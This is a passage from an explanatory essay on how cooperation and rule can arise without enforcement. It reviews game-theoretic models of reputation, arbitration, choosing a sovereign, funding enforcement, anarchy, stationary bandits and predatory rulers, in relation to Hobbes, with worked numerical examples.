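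More finely graded opinions also help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each observer keeps a running score for everyone else, adding a point for each good act and subtracting one for each bad act. A person counts as good while their score is above a threshold, so one misreading rarely changes whether an observer sees them as good. In simulations with 50 people and a 5 per cent error rate, three of the leading eight prevailed more than 80 per cent of the time.

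Reputation therefore doesn't strictly require a public authority, but without one it depends on people sharing a suitable norm and observing enough of each other's behaviour. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), people learn a partner's reputation only with some probability and otherwise assume it is good. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, and refusing gives someone a bad reputation for one round. With δ = 0.9, the expected loss from refusing is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times the chance that the next partner knows about it. Helping is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 22 per cent.

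A third party could supply the missing agreement. Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) note in *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common* that even an inaccurate arbitrator provides a public signal. Both sides then know what to expect of each other after a misunderstanding, whoever was at fault.

### A judge without force

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a judge who keeps a public record but cannot enforce judgments. The model was inspired by the private law of medieval merchants, particularly at the fairs of Champagne. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts at those fairs, so the model may not describe them well, but it can still show what a judge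 without force could achieve.

Traders in the model never meet the same partner twice, and no news of their conduct reaches later partners. Left to themselves, they would always cheat. The judge adds these steps to each trade:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid the fee can complain, which costs something more.
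4. The judge investigates and orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

In equilibrium, nobody trades honestly with a person who has an unpaid judgment, or in any deal where one side hasn't consulted the judge. A cheat therefore pays damages to keep trading. The damages have to cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining. They also have to be less than the value of future trade to the cheat, or the cheat would refuse to pay.

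Suppose honest trade yields 1, cheating an honest partner yields 2, and filing a complaint costs little. The system then works if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(2 − Q), where Q is the fee for learning about past offences. This threshold is 0.53 for a fee of 0.1 and 0.67 for a fee of 0.5. It would be 0.5 if everyone learned of every offence for free. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so the fee is the only cost traders bear.

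The rules also give traders a selfish reason to do things that mostly benefit others. Checking a partner's record helps deter cheating in general, so each trader would rather leave it to everyone else. But the judge hears complaints only from traders who checked, and partners cheat those who didn't. Complaining also costs money, and it is worth the money to the victim only because there are damages to collect.

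The judge might abuse this position, for example by threatening to report a false judgment against an honest trader who won't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which traders refuse and skip that round's trade, because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand forever. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing, so the judge has no reason to make the threat. Traders must be more patient to sustain this equilibrium. With a fee of 0.5, δ must be at least 0.75 instead of 0.67.

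A bribe from a guilty trader is harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner, and share the proceeds with the judge. Both gain, and the victim doesn't know about the bargain. Milgrom and colleagues suspect this is the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve it.

### Is the judge already a sovereign?

The judge comes close to being a sovereign. Traders pay when the judge orders it, and a false report from the judge could ruin an honest trader. The judge's power depends on the traders' willingness to boycott each other, but Hobbes's sovereign similarly depends on the subjects' strength. Vanderschraaf compares setting up such a judge to the steps that institute Leviathan, except that the threat of shunning replaces force.

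The main difference is how much the judge can take away. A trader who loses access to the market loses only the gains from future trade, which are worth 8.1 when δ = 0.9 and the fee is 0.1, so someone who could gain 20 from a single theft would accept the loss. A raider who never trades loses nothing. In Hobbes's reply to the Foole, the penalty is heavier because a man whom no defensive group will accept is likely to die. Reputation within such a group could deter more serious offences than reputation in a market, as long as the excluded man can't join a rival group or form one with other outcasts.

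Vanderschraaf concludes that a society may need an institution to spread information about cheats more than it needs a government to punish them. Hobbes could partly agree, since he says that people in the state of nature have no letters, which makes lasting public records hard to keep. On this view, the main advantage of a sovereign with force might be lower costs. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a state able to seize a cheat's property saves traders the cost of checking every partner.

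A judge with a list should be easier to create than a ruler with an army, but all the traders must still consult the same judge. If half followed one judge and half another, a trader condemned by the first could keep trading with the second's followers, and each side would see the other dealing with people it considered guilty.

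## How could people agree on a ruler when nobody can enforce the agreement?

People who want a ruler have to settle on the same one, because a ruler whom only half the people obey will have to fight the other half. Similarly, a judge can't shut a cheat out of the market if only half the traders consult him. People also have to give the ruler the power to punish, and somebody has to bear the burden of punishing. Hobbes puts all three tasks into a single covenant, but only the last looks much like a prisoner's dilemma.

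### Choosing one person

Jean Hampton's way out of Hobbes's circle starts from a claim about what people want. Everyone would like to be sovereign, but would rather live under somebody else than have no sovereign at all. Pomona College's *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* (2013), a seminar handout, illustrates the choice with two candidates called Charles and Oliver, like the rivals in the English civil war. With numbers in place of the handout's rankings, and A's payoff first, the game is:

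| | B backs Charles | B backs Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs Charles** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs Oliver** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If A expects B to back Oliver, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by holding out for Charles. Agreement on either candidate is therefore an equilibrium. It doesn't require a binding promise, because neither person could gain by breaking one. Hampton's chapter *Hobbes's social contract* opens with David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised to.

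A and B could still fail to agree, because there is also an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, backing their own favourite three-fifths of the time. They then agree only 48 per cent of the time and get 1.2 each on average, so either would do better by openly giving in.

Hampton suggests a series of ballots. Everyone might vote for themselves at first, then move to candidates with a better chance, until somebody has a majority. A voter who values her favourite at 3 and the front runner at 2 should switch once her vote is more than one and a half times as likely to secure agreement on the front runner as on her favourite. Each public count also shows everyone how support is shifting, which makes the leading candidate more salient, or easier to pick out.

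Zenzinger objects that the short-sighted people in Hampton's state of nature couldn't take part in choosing a sovereign. Some wouldn't understand that another round was coming and others wouldn't care, so neither group would have a reason to give up their first choice, even for the promise of a turn later. The prudent would have to choose without them. This is a problem for anyone who wants the sovereign to rest on universal agreement, but a smaller one for explaining how a sovereign could emerge. Zenzinger accepts that even short-sighted people would submit to a sovereign who already had others' support, because the threat from such a sovereign is immediate.

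Drawing lots would be quicker than voting. In the table, a fair coin toss gives A and B 2.5 each on average, and the loser has no reason to reject the result, since backing the losing candidate alone yields nothing. Some experimental evidence suggests this can work. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play a version of the game of chicken. Players tended to reach the equilibrium that a message pointed to, even when they could see that a random device had picked the message.

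People would still have to agree on a procedure, such as a lottery or a ballot. That is another coordination problem, though probably an easier one, since there are fewer procedures than candidates and nobody knows in advance who will win a fair lottery.

Mikelman credits Vanderschraaf with an argument for choosing the sovereign by lottery, and asks what an election could add. Richard Peters, Richard Tuck and Russell Hardin all read Hobbes, in different ways, as thinking that it hardly matters who the sovereign is. If it hardly matters, Mikelman argues, people would start by voting for friends and relatives who might do them favours, and the person with the most friends and relatives would win. A lottery would find an equally good ruler with less trouble.

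Mikelman thinks Hobbes did care who ruled. Hobbes warns that sovereigns weaken the state by punishing innocent people or by failing to teach their subjects why they should obey. He also agrees with Plato that civil wars will not end until sovereigns are philosophers. People who believed this would vote for ability, which would give an election an advantage over a lottery.

The advantage may be small, because voters can only judge people they have met. Suppose 300 people know one candidate and a third of them think she is able, while 60 people know another and all of them think he is able. She starts with 100 votes to his 60. In later rounds, people who know neither candidate will join the one who is ahead, so being widely known helps a candidate at least as much as being good at governing.

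Vanderschraaf (2001), in *Instituting the Hobbesian commonwealth*, reconstructs the founding of the commonwealth from Hobbes's own premises and concludes that agreement can produce essentially the same result as conquest. Hobbes wanted the two to be equivalent, but Vanderschraaf points out that this makes the agreement a weak justification for the ruler. Vanderschraaf's own version drops Hobbes's premise that absolute monarchy is the best form of government and uses the agreement to justify a democracy.

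### Is any ruler better than none?

The losers in Hampton's account accept the result because they prefer the winner's rule to having no ruler. Suppose instead that A and B already keep the peace fairly well, so that having no ruler is worth 2.4 to each of them rather than 0. Both would agree in advance to choose the ruler by a coin toss, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. But the loser would get 2 by obeying and 2.4 by refusing, and so would refuse. This brings back Hobbes's circle, because the promise to accept the result needs an enforcer before there is a ruler to enforce it.

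Hampton's solution therefore works best when life without a ruler is bad for everyone. Groups that manage well on their own, like Michael Taylor's conditional cooperators, might fail to appoint a ruler even if they would gain from one on average.

If only A can live tolerably without a ruler, A gets to choose the ruler. A does better by backing Charles whatever B does, and B, who would get 0 without a ruler, then does better by backing him too. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, recalls the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power affects which outcome prevails when people need to coordinate but disagree about how. Here, A's power comes from needing a ruler less than B does.

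An incompetent ruler could also let the war return, as Mikelman notes. Suppose that peace under a ruler is worth 2 a year, war is worth 0, and δ is 0.9. A ruler with a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year is worth about 18 in total, and one with a 20 per cent chance is worth about 7. People therefore have good reason to choose carefully, though even the worse ruler is better than none.

The risk of choosing a tyrant is a more serious problem for Hampton's argument. If a decent ruler is worth 2 a year and a tyrant −6, accepting a stranger is worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below a quarter. In a large population, nearly every candidate is a stranger to nearly every voter. Limits on what rulers can do, which a later section covers, would make the choice less risky.

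People could also start with leaders who have only a small job. Hooper et al. (2010) mention that some otherwise egalitarian societies in the Amazon have leaders for cooperative tasks such as fishing with poison. Someone who dislikes the choice of fishing leader loses little by going along with it.

### How expectations create power

Suppose everyone has agreed on Oliver as ruler. By Hobbes's argument from equality, one man can't force the rest to obey. Hampton thinks people would surrender to Oliver anyway. In Zenzinger's account of Hampton's game, A and B each do better by surrendering, whatever the other does, because each fears the combined strength of the sovereign and the other person.

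Obedience is harder to establish than this suggests. With two subjects, the sovereign and one helper outnumber the person who holds out. But with a thousand subjects, the first to surrender joins the sovereign against 999 others. In a large population, people have reason to obey only if they expect enough others to obey too.

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) gives an example with a speed limit. Each driver gains 1 from speeding and faces an expected penalty of 2x, where x is the share of drivers who obey the limit. The penalty rises with x because speeders stand out more when there are fewer of them. It is an equilibrium for everyone to obey, since a speeder would gain 1 and expect to lose 2, but also for everyone to speed, since the expected penalty is then zero. The tipping point is x = 1/2, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

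If people obey a ruler for similar reasons, Hobbes's rule that everyone must accept the majority's choice has a practical use. A public count showing that more than half the people support Oliver could persuade everyone that the others will obey him, which would make obeying him each person's best choice.

The ruler needn't be strong, because his authority comes from people acting on what he says. Mailath and colleagues describe an elderly Mafia don who orders a reluctant subordinate to kill an informer. The don is too frail to hurt anyone, but the subordinate expects other members to kill him if he refuses, and they would do it because they fear being killed if they refuse.

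Hobbes came close to this idea. The Pomona College notes *Hobbes's social contract* suggest that his discussion of power in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* could explain how the sovereign gets actual force. He writes there that "Reputation of power, is Power", because it attracts people who need protection. Their support then makes the reputation true.

### What founding words can and cannot do

A large enough fine removes the temptation to defect, but only if somebody imposes it. Odorović (2020), reviewing Kaushik Basu's *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), describes the threat of punishment as the intuitive explanation of why written laws change what people do. But the people who punish also choose whether to act, and a written law doesn't force them to.

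Basu illustrates this by adding a third player to a prisoner's dilemma. The third player, whom we can think of as an officer, either ignores defection or fines each defector 2:

| | Officer ignores defection | Officer fines defectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7 each, officer 0 | 7 each, officer 1 |
| **One defects** | defector 8, victim 1, officer 2 | defector 6, victim 1, officer 1 |
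| **Both defect** | 2 each, officer 2 | 0 each, officer 1 |

In one equilibrium, both players cooperate and the officer would fine a defector. A defector would get 6 instead of 7, and an officer who ignored the defection would get 0 instead of 1. In another equilibrium, both players defect and the officer does nothing. The officer's payoffs are artificial, but they show that a new law against defection can leave every payoff in the table unchanged. If the law works, it does so by changing what the players and the officer expect of one another.

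Mailath and colleagues make the same argument about society as a whole. Their "Game of Life" includes everyone and everything each person could do, such as arresting people, resisting arrest or refusing to guard a prison. Passing a law doesn't change what anyone is physically able to do, so unless it changes people's information or how much they value the results, it can't create a new equilibrium. A population that would pay a 12.27 per cent tax under a tax law could, in principle, pay the same tax without the law if judges and jailers acted as if it existed.

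Behaviour sometimes differs from written law. Mailath and colleagues point out that California kept using Mexican law long after the United States took the territory from Mexico. Connecticut had a law against contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly.

Hobbes's founding covenant therefore can't produce any outcome that wasn't already an equilibrium. If people would disobey Oliver even when everyone else obeyed him, no oath would give him power. If obedience is an equilibrium, the oath needs no force of its own and only has to lead people to expect obedience. Hobbes's remark that covenants are "but words, and breath" is thus less damaging to his own covenant than it first appears.

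There are two qualifications. An oath might change how people value the outcomes by making them feel guilty about disobeying, or afraid of God. Mailath and colleagues set this aside, though they think it happens. Words can also carry information. Suppose some drivers are reckless and will speed no matter what, while the rest are prudent and will obey the limit if they expect at least half of all drivers to obey. There is a one-quarter chance that a third of drivers are reckless and a three-quarters chance that two-thirds are. A driver who knows only that she is prudent should raise the chance that just a third are reckless to 40 per cent. Even if every prudent driver obeyed, she would expect only 47 per cent of drivers to obey, so she speeds, and so does everyone else.

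A court that knows whether most drivers are prudent can do better by announcing a speed limit only when they are. The prudent drivers then have good reason to obey. If the court announces a limit when most drivers are not prudent, it may prevent some accidents now, but most drivers will ignore the limit and the court will lose its authority. In this example, the court has reason not to announce a limit in that case if its discount factor is at least two-thirds.

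A founding assembly could reveal how many people are willing to obey, but a show of hands might not be reliable, because reckless drivers who benefit enough from other people's caution would raise their hands too.

None of this determines who will rule. Mailath and colleagues show that when people mainly want to coordinate, any one of them can be the person everyone follows in equilibrium. Better information, stubbornness or accident may help someone become that person. In another of their models, three people repeatedly choose between two actions. They start by following the majority, switch to following one person if that person alone turns out to be right, and switch back if that person is wrong and the other two are right.

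If each member of the group is right 70 per cent of the time, they spend about 56 per cent of their time following one person. Following the majority would be better, since the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. The model leaves out the power to punish, but it shows how a group can come to follow one person without ever deciding that one leader is best.

### Who pays for enforcement?

A ruler's order to arrest a violent criminal is useless if everybody leaves the arrest to someone else. Each subject wants the criminal in jail but would rather someone else risk being stabbed. *Second-order free riding* means benefiting from the punishment of free riders while leaving the effort and risk of punishing them to others.

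Hampton replies that helping is sometimes worthwhile because the outcome depends on it. If two of three neighbours can drain a meadow, someone who expects exactly one of the others to help may do better by joining in. Zenzinger doubts that short-sighted people would manage even this. The argument is also harder to apply to a large police force, where one recruit rarely changes the outcome.

Okada (1993), in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements*, models people who negotiate over an enforcement agency before they decide whether to cooperate. A simpler version of the game, which Okada, in *Cooperation and Institution in Games*, describes, has three stages:

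1. Each person decides whether to join an enforcement body.
2. Those who join vote on whether to set it up, and a single veto stops it.
3. Everyone decides whether to contribute. The body makes its members contribute, but outsiders can do as they like.

Taylor's night watch involves ten families. A family that keeps watch gives up 10 and provides every family with a benefit of 3, including those that don't help. If nobody keeps watch, every family gets 0. Suppose that an enforcement body needs 12 per round, split equally among its members.

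| Families in the body | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 7 | 9.3 | 21 |
| 9 | 15.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 18.8 | – |

If only four families joined the body, they would veto it because they would be better off without it. Five would accept it, and none of the five could gain by staying out, because the other four would then veto the body and everyone would get 0. An enforcement body can therefore form despite second-order free riding, as long as each member knows that the body depends on them.

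Bodies of any size from five to ten are possible in equilibrium, but the larger ones are fragile. All ten families could join if each believed that the other nine would refuse to go ahead without it. But the nine would get 15.7 each by going ahead and nothing by refusing, so the tenth has good reason to doubt that they would refuse. If they went ahead, it would get 27 by staying out. Okada reports that if each player must have a single best choice at every stage, only the smallest workable body remains possible. The ten families would then gain 88 in total, less than half of the 188 they would gain if all joined.

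Laboratory groups have done better than this, perhaps because people dislike supporting free riders. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) confirmed in four-person games that people form such bodies, and Okada reports that about three-quarters of those formed included everyone.

Even five families may not manage it if they can't arrange which five will join. Suppose each family joins at random with the same probability, and any five or more who join will approve the body. In equilibrium, each of the ten families joins about 20 per cent of the time, and five or more join only about 3 per cent of the time. With twenty families, each joins about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance of success is about 1 per cent. Okada's 1993 paper finds the same tendency in its own model, where each person's chance of taking part falls towards zero as the population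 grows.

A small group might grow if outsiders can join later. Okada describes a model by Maruta and Okada (2012) in which patient members enforce cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, so they don't need a separate enforcer. If four families kept watch, they would get 2 each and the six outsiders would get 12 each. An outsider who joined alone would get only 5, but if four agreed to join only together, they would get 14 each. The last two would then get 24 each and have no reason to join. In this model, a group grows until no further change would benefit everybody, provided that members never leave.

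A few people may also be willing to pay more than their share. According to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, either an elite or a majority can lead reform, because large and small traders gain different amounts from formal enforcement. If one family with a large herd paid the whole 12, four families would be enough again. People may also value having a single leader for other reasons. In the simulations in *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019), groups came to prefer a single leader despite the drawbacks, because having one helped them reach decisions faster, especially as they grew.

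### Paying for punishment in advance

Okada's three-stage game assumes that the body can make its members contribute. A separate question is whether people would keep contributing to punishment if they were free to stop.

Suppose all ten families keep watch, and each also pays 1 in advance into a fund that fines shirkers. The fine is 1 for every other family that has paid. A family that neither watches nor pays saves 8 but is fined 9, so shirking leaves it worse off. But a family that watches without paying saves 1 and isn't fined, and others will probably copy it. Once four families have stopped paying, the fine is at most 6, which is less than the 7 a family saves by not watching, so the watch collapses.

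The fund survives if it also fines families that don't pay. A family that watches but doesn't pay then saves 1 and loses 9. These fines are possible because families pay in advance. The fee is due even when nobody shirks, so it is obvious who hasn't paid. When neighbours punish shirkers themselves, a family's unwillingness to help can stay hidden until there is someone to punish.

Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010) compared the two systems in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, using an evolutionary model in which people tend to copy those who are doing well. Punishment by individuals did better when second-order free riders went unpunished, and the fund did better when they were punished. The fund is more stable, but it is wasteful because our ten families would pay 10 every round even if they never had anyone to fine.

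This arrangement is also hard to start. If nobody else watches or pays, the first family to do both loses 8 and threatens the others with a fine of only 1. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* describes this as a social trap, in which an institution may be able to protect a cooperative society from free riders but unable to convert a society of free riders except at a very high cost.

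Letting people opt out can help them escape. Suppose the families farm a common field. Each contribution of 10 produces a harvest of 30, which the participants share equally, and a family that stays out earns 5 on its own. The escape could go like this:

1. With ten participants, a family gets back only 3 of the 10 it contributes. Everyone shirks and gets 0, so families start leaving to earn 5 alone.
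2. When only two participants are left, each gets back 15 from contributing 10. Both contribute, and each ends up with 20.
3. Other families see this and return. Once there are more than three participants, shirking pays again, unless a fund is in place to deter it.

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, people who pay into a fund for punishing free riders can become established while few others are taking part. If the fund also punishes second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't pay into it, it can sustain cooperation as people return.

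Opting out has the opposite effect in Okada's game, because a family that leaves the watch still enjoys the safety that others provide, while leaving the common field means giving up a share of the harvest. Whether a voluntary enforcer can survive therefore depends partly on whether it can withhold its benefits from people who don't join.

Hobbes's covenant withholds its benefits from outsiders, because anyone who rejects the majority's choice remains in the condition of war. If the night watch protected only its members, outsiders would get 0 instead of 15 or more, and every family would want to join once four others had. But this works only if the watch can leave outsiders exposed to raiders without endangering its members. Also, a family that joins because its neighbours will otherwise leave it to the raiders isn't choosing very freely.

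## Can a ruler arise by force rather than agreement?

A conqueror doesn't need people to agree on a ruler beforehand. In Hobbes's commonwealth by acquisition, the defeated submit to save their lives. But Hobbes also thought people were too equal for anyone to overpower all the rest, so a theory of conquest has to explain how one person becomes strong enough to do so, and why he would then stop people robbing each other instead of robbing them all himself.

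### When nobody can win

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Its examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners fighting off claim jumpers in the California gold rush. Such anarchy can be fairly orderly. Everyone divides their effort between using what they have and fighting to keep it or get more, and the balance may last a long time.

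Whether it lasts depends on how decisive fighting is. Suppose two clans fight over a valley, with fighting efforts F₁ and F₂. A standard formula, which Hirshleifer analysed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives the first clan this share of the valley:

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The number m measures decisiveness. If the first clan fights twice as hard as the second, it gets 59 per cent of the valley when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1, and 80 per cent when m is 2.

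Land also feeds fighters, so today's winnings affect the next fight. Suppose the first clan starts with 60 per cent of the valley, and both clans always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting. The first clan's share then changes as follows:

| m | Start | After one fight | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
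| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

When m is below 1, the valley drifts back towards an even split between the clans. When m is above 1, a modest lead grows until one clan has nearly everything. Stone walls probably lower m and siege guns probably raise it, so the same people might live in lasting anarchy in one century and under a conqueror in the next.

Hirshleifer's second condition is that people must have enough left to live on. Suppose each of two equal clans chooses its fighting effort to maximise what it can produce in the long run. Each then devotes m/(2 − m) of its resources to fighting, which is a third when m is 0.5 and two-thirds when m is 0.8. If a clan needs 40 per cent of its resources to survive, anarchy fails at 0.8 because only a third is left, even though neither clan could have conquered the other. Each clan fights more when there are more rivals. With ten equal clans and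 m at 0.5, each devotes about 47 per cent of its resources to fighting. When anarchy fails, it may give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless condition that Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

Rough equality between individuals therefore protects less against conquest than Hobbes suggests, because a small difference between groups can grow. However, each clan in this example already fights as a unit, and the formula doesn't explain how somebody got its members to obey.

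### Protection as a business

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a less violent route in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People without a state first band together to defend one another. They get tired of always being on call, so some of them set up agencies that sell protection. Sooner or later the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is in the right and fight. Nozick considers three outcomes:

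- One agency usually wins, and the loser's clients switch to it.
- Each agency wins near its own base, so people move, or the agencies settle on a border.
- The agencies are evenly matched, get tired of costly battles, and agree to accept the decisions of a common judge.

In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one agency or one system of courts, without anyone having to plan this or sign a founding covenant.

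The contest formula suggests that this process could work even where conquest doesn't. Suppose an agency has 60 per cent of the clients and its strength is proportional to their number. When m is 0.5, it wins only 55 per cent of its fights. A clan in that position would slowly lose its lead, but the agency keeps growing because, at equal fees, clients prefer the agency that wins more often. The smaller agency might survive by charging less.

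Nozick's dominant agency then forbids outsiders from enforcing their rights against its clients by methods it thinks unreliable. Nozick argues that it owes them compensation, and that the cheapest way to provide it may be to protect them too. The result is a minimal state that protects everyone in its territory.

This last step relies on the agency respecting other people's rights, so it doesn't fit Hobbes's problem well. A self-interested agency would have no reason to compensate outsiders who are too weak to resist it. Once it had beaten all its rivals, its clients could also no longer keep its fees down by threatening to leave, because they would have no other agency to join.

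### Why a settled robber takes less than everything

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts with people who have no respect for rights. Roving bandits take whatever they find, because anything they leave will go to the next gang. Villagers who expect this produce little, which leaves less for the bandits to steal. Both sides can be better off if one bandit drives out the others, settles down and takes a regular share as tax.

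Suppose a village produces 100 when it expects to keep its whole harvest, and proportionally less as the tax rises:

| Tax rate | Harvest | Bandit gets | Village keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The settled bandit does best by taking half. He also gains from stopping other thieves, since fear of theft would shrink the harvest he taxes. For the same reason, he may pay for improvements. If a canal would raise every harvest in the table by half, his income at a 50 per cent tax would rise from 25 to 37.5, so he would pay up to 12.5 a year for it. He would refuse if it cost 15, even though it would add 25 to the harvest.

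This bandit must still resist seizing the whole harvest. Suppose the village has produced 50 and would never farm for him again if he took it all. He can take 50 now, or 25 this year and every year after. Restraint is worthwhile if his discount factor is at least 0.5. If he values next year's income nine-tenths as much as this year's, he needs at least about a 56 per cent chance of staying in power from one year to the next. Olson's argument therefore applies to a secure autocrat, while one who expects to fall soon has much the same incentives as a roving bandit.

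No one enforces the ruler's promise to keep the tax moderate. The village's threat to stop farming deters him from raising it, much as the threat of lost cooperation deters two neighbours from cheating each other.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether settled rulers are this businesslike, citing Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. The objection is serious because the calculation depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who cares about revenue has a reason to keep farmers productive, but one who cares more about crushing rivals or remaking society might accept a ruined harvest.

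### Robbing the robbers

In Olson's account, the ruler protects people because he has a stake in what they produce. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) finds that a ruler might deter robbery without such a stake. In the paper's model, agents differ in power, and a stronger agent can rob a weaker one at a cost. In the first period, each agent chooses to cooperate or to prepare for robbery. Everyone sees these choices, and in the second period those who prepared can rob weaker agents.

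In their numerical example, taking an amount s from one victim costs the robber

s²/320 + s(160 − h)/320,

where h is the amount that the victim has stolen from others. The first part makes each additional unit harder to take than the last. The second part makes it cheaper to rob a robber than an honest person. The reasoning is that a robber has a pile of movable loot, which is easy to carry off. This works for goods that keep, such as grain (a later section covers the evidence on crops).

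Suppose first that there are only two agents. Each has 100, or 110 if they cooperate. The stronger agent's best robbery uses up 60 of his 100 and takes 80 from the weaker agent. This leaves him with 120, which is more than the 110 he would have by cooperating, so he robs the weaker agent, who is left with 20.

Now a third agent joins, a ruler who is stronger than both. If the other two cooperate, the ruler's best robbery is again to take 80 in total at a cost of 60. He can take 40 from each, which leaves them both with 70. If the middle agent robs the weakest instead, the middle agent becomes the cheaper target, and the ruler takes 120 from him alone at a cost of 75.

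| | Middle agent has | Weakest agent has | Ruler gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 120 | 20 | – |
| Ruler, others cooperate | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Ruler, middle agent robs | 0 | 20 | 45 |

The middle agent therefore cooperates. (The working paper prints costs of 40 and 60 for the two sizes of robbery, but its own cost function gives 60 and 75. The corrected costs reduce the stronger agent's payoff in the two-agent case from 140 to 120, which doesn't change the result.)

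The ruler punishes the robber because the robber is the easiest source of money. Nobody has to persuade him to do it, so the second-order free-riding problem of voluntary enforcement doesn't arise.

If the ruler takes the 80 evenly from the two agents, his arrival leaves the middle agent 50 worse off and the weakest 50 better off. Their combined total stays at 140 because the ruler takes the entire net benefit of their cooperation. He could also divide the 80 unevenly, since taking it from one agent is no harder than taking it from the other. But even if he took it all from the weakest, the middle agent would have only 110, down from 120, and the weakest would have 30, up from 20. The middle agent loses and the weakest gains however he divides it, so they would never have agreed unanimously to appoint him. He didn't need their agreement to become ruler.

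### Does the ruler want order?

The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that this ruler is an enforcer, because he gains 45 when the middle agent commits a robbery and only 20 when everyone behaves.

The ruler would do even better if he promised to take only 45 from the middle agent after a robbery. The middle agent would end up with 75 instead of 70, the ruler would gain about 27 instead of 20, and the weakest agent would be back to 20. The two strongest agents would both gain from this deal, but the middle agent can't rely on it, because after the robbery the ruler would rather take 120 and nothing can stop him. The weakest agent is safe only because the ruler can't make a credible promise.

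That protection may not survive repeated dealings. A ruler who meets the same middle agent every year could build a reputation for keeping such bargains, and the result would look like a king who lets his barons plunder the peasants in return for a cut. Anderlini and colleagues deliberately leave repeated dealings out of their model, so their result doesn't rule this out.

The cost of robbery depends on the total taken, so the ruler still takes 80 when the population grows, and each subject pays less. With more than eight subjects, each pays less than the 10 that cooperation adds. Anderlini and colleagues prove that, with enough agents, an equilibrium in which everyone but the ruler cooperates exists for any ranking of the agents below him.

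But a larger population can also sustain mass robbery. Suppose the ruler has 20 pairs of subjects, each with a strong member and a weak one. If everyone cooperates, each subject pays 2 and keeps 108, and a strong member who robs alone ends up with nothing. If all 20 strong members rob their partners, the ruler spreads his 120 across them and takes only 6 from each. Each robber then has 114, but would have only 110 if he alone stopped. Mass robbery is therefore an equilibrium too, as it is whenever there are more than twelve such pairs.

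Anderlini and colleagues call this outcome a coordination failure, but in this example only the weak lose from it. The strong members get 114 instead of 108, and the ruler gains 45 instead of 20. The ruler could rescue the weak by singling out a few robbers and making this known in advance, but he has no reason to. The amount he takes doesn't depend on how much his subjects produce, so unlike Olson's bandit, he has no stake in their prosperity.

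How many agents rob depends on the shape of the hierarchy. If the agents form a single chain, where one of any two is stronger than the other, at most two of them rob in any equilibrium. Three robbers in a row can't last, because the middle one loses more to the robber above than he takes from the one below. Mass robbery requires many strong agents, none stronger than another, with only the ruler above them.

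### What the strongest agent takes for granted

The result depends heavily on robbers being easier to rob than honest people. A man who has just robbed his neighbour has weapons and perhaps a gang as well as loot. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that robbers could spend their gains on defence, but set this aside as something for more developed societies. In their example, the choice of victim depends only on who is easiest to rob. If armed robbers were even slightly harder to rob than farmers, the ruler would leave them alone and take everything from the farmers, and the threat that keeps the middle agent honest would disappear.

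The other assumptions are demanding too. There are only two periods. Everyone knows the ranking and sees who has prepared for robbery, so a middle agent can't rob in secret. The weak can't combine against the strong, though their ability to do so was Hobbes's main reason for thinking people equal. One agent ranks above all the others from the start. Anderlini and colleagues say that a top group could take this agent's place, but its members would have to coordinate, which raises the problem of agreement again. EconPapers lists the published version in the *Journal of Law and Economics* with a 2026 date.

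The model explains how the strongest agent could end up deterring others, but not where that agent comes from. Hirshleifer's snowballing clan is one possible source. Combining the two isn't straightforward, because the clan's leader needs followers who could themselves be tempted to rob.

### Are people better off under a conqueror?

Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, are more pessimistic. In their model, rulers tax for their own ends, and both output and ordinary people's welfare can be lower than under anarchy or organised banditry. Such a state may protect its subjects and look much like one founded by agreement. But it chooses which services to provide based on the revenue they raise, and these services can make people worse off once taxes adjust.

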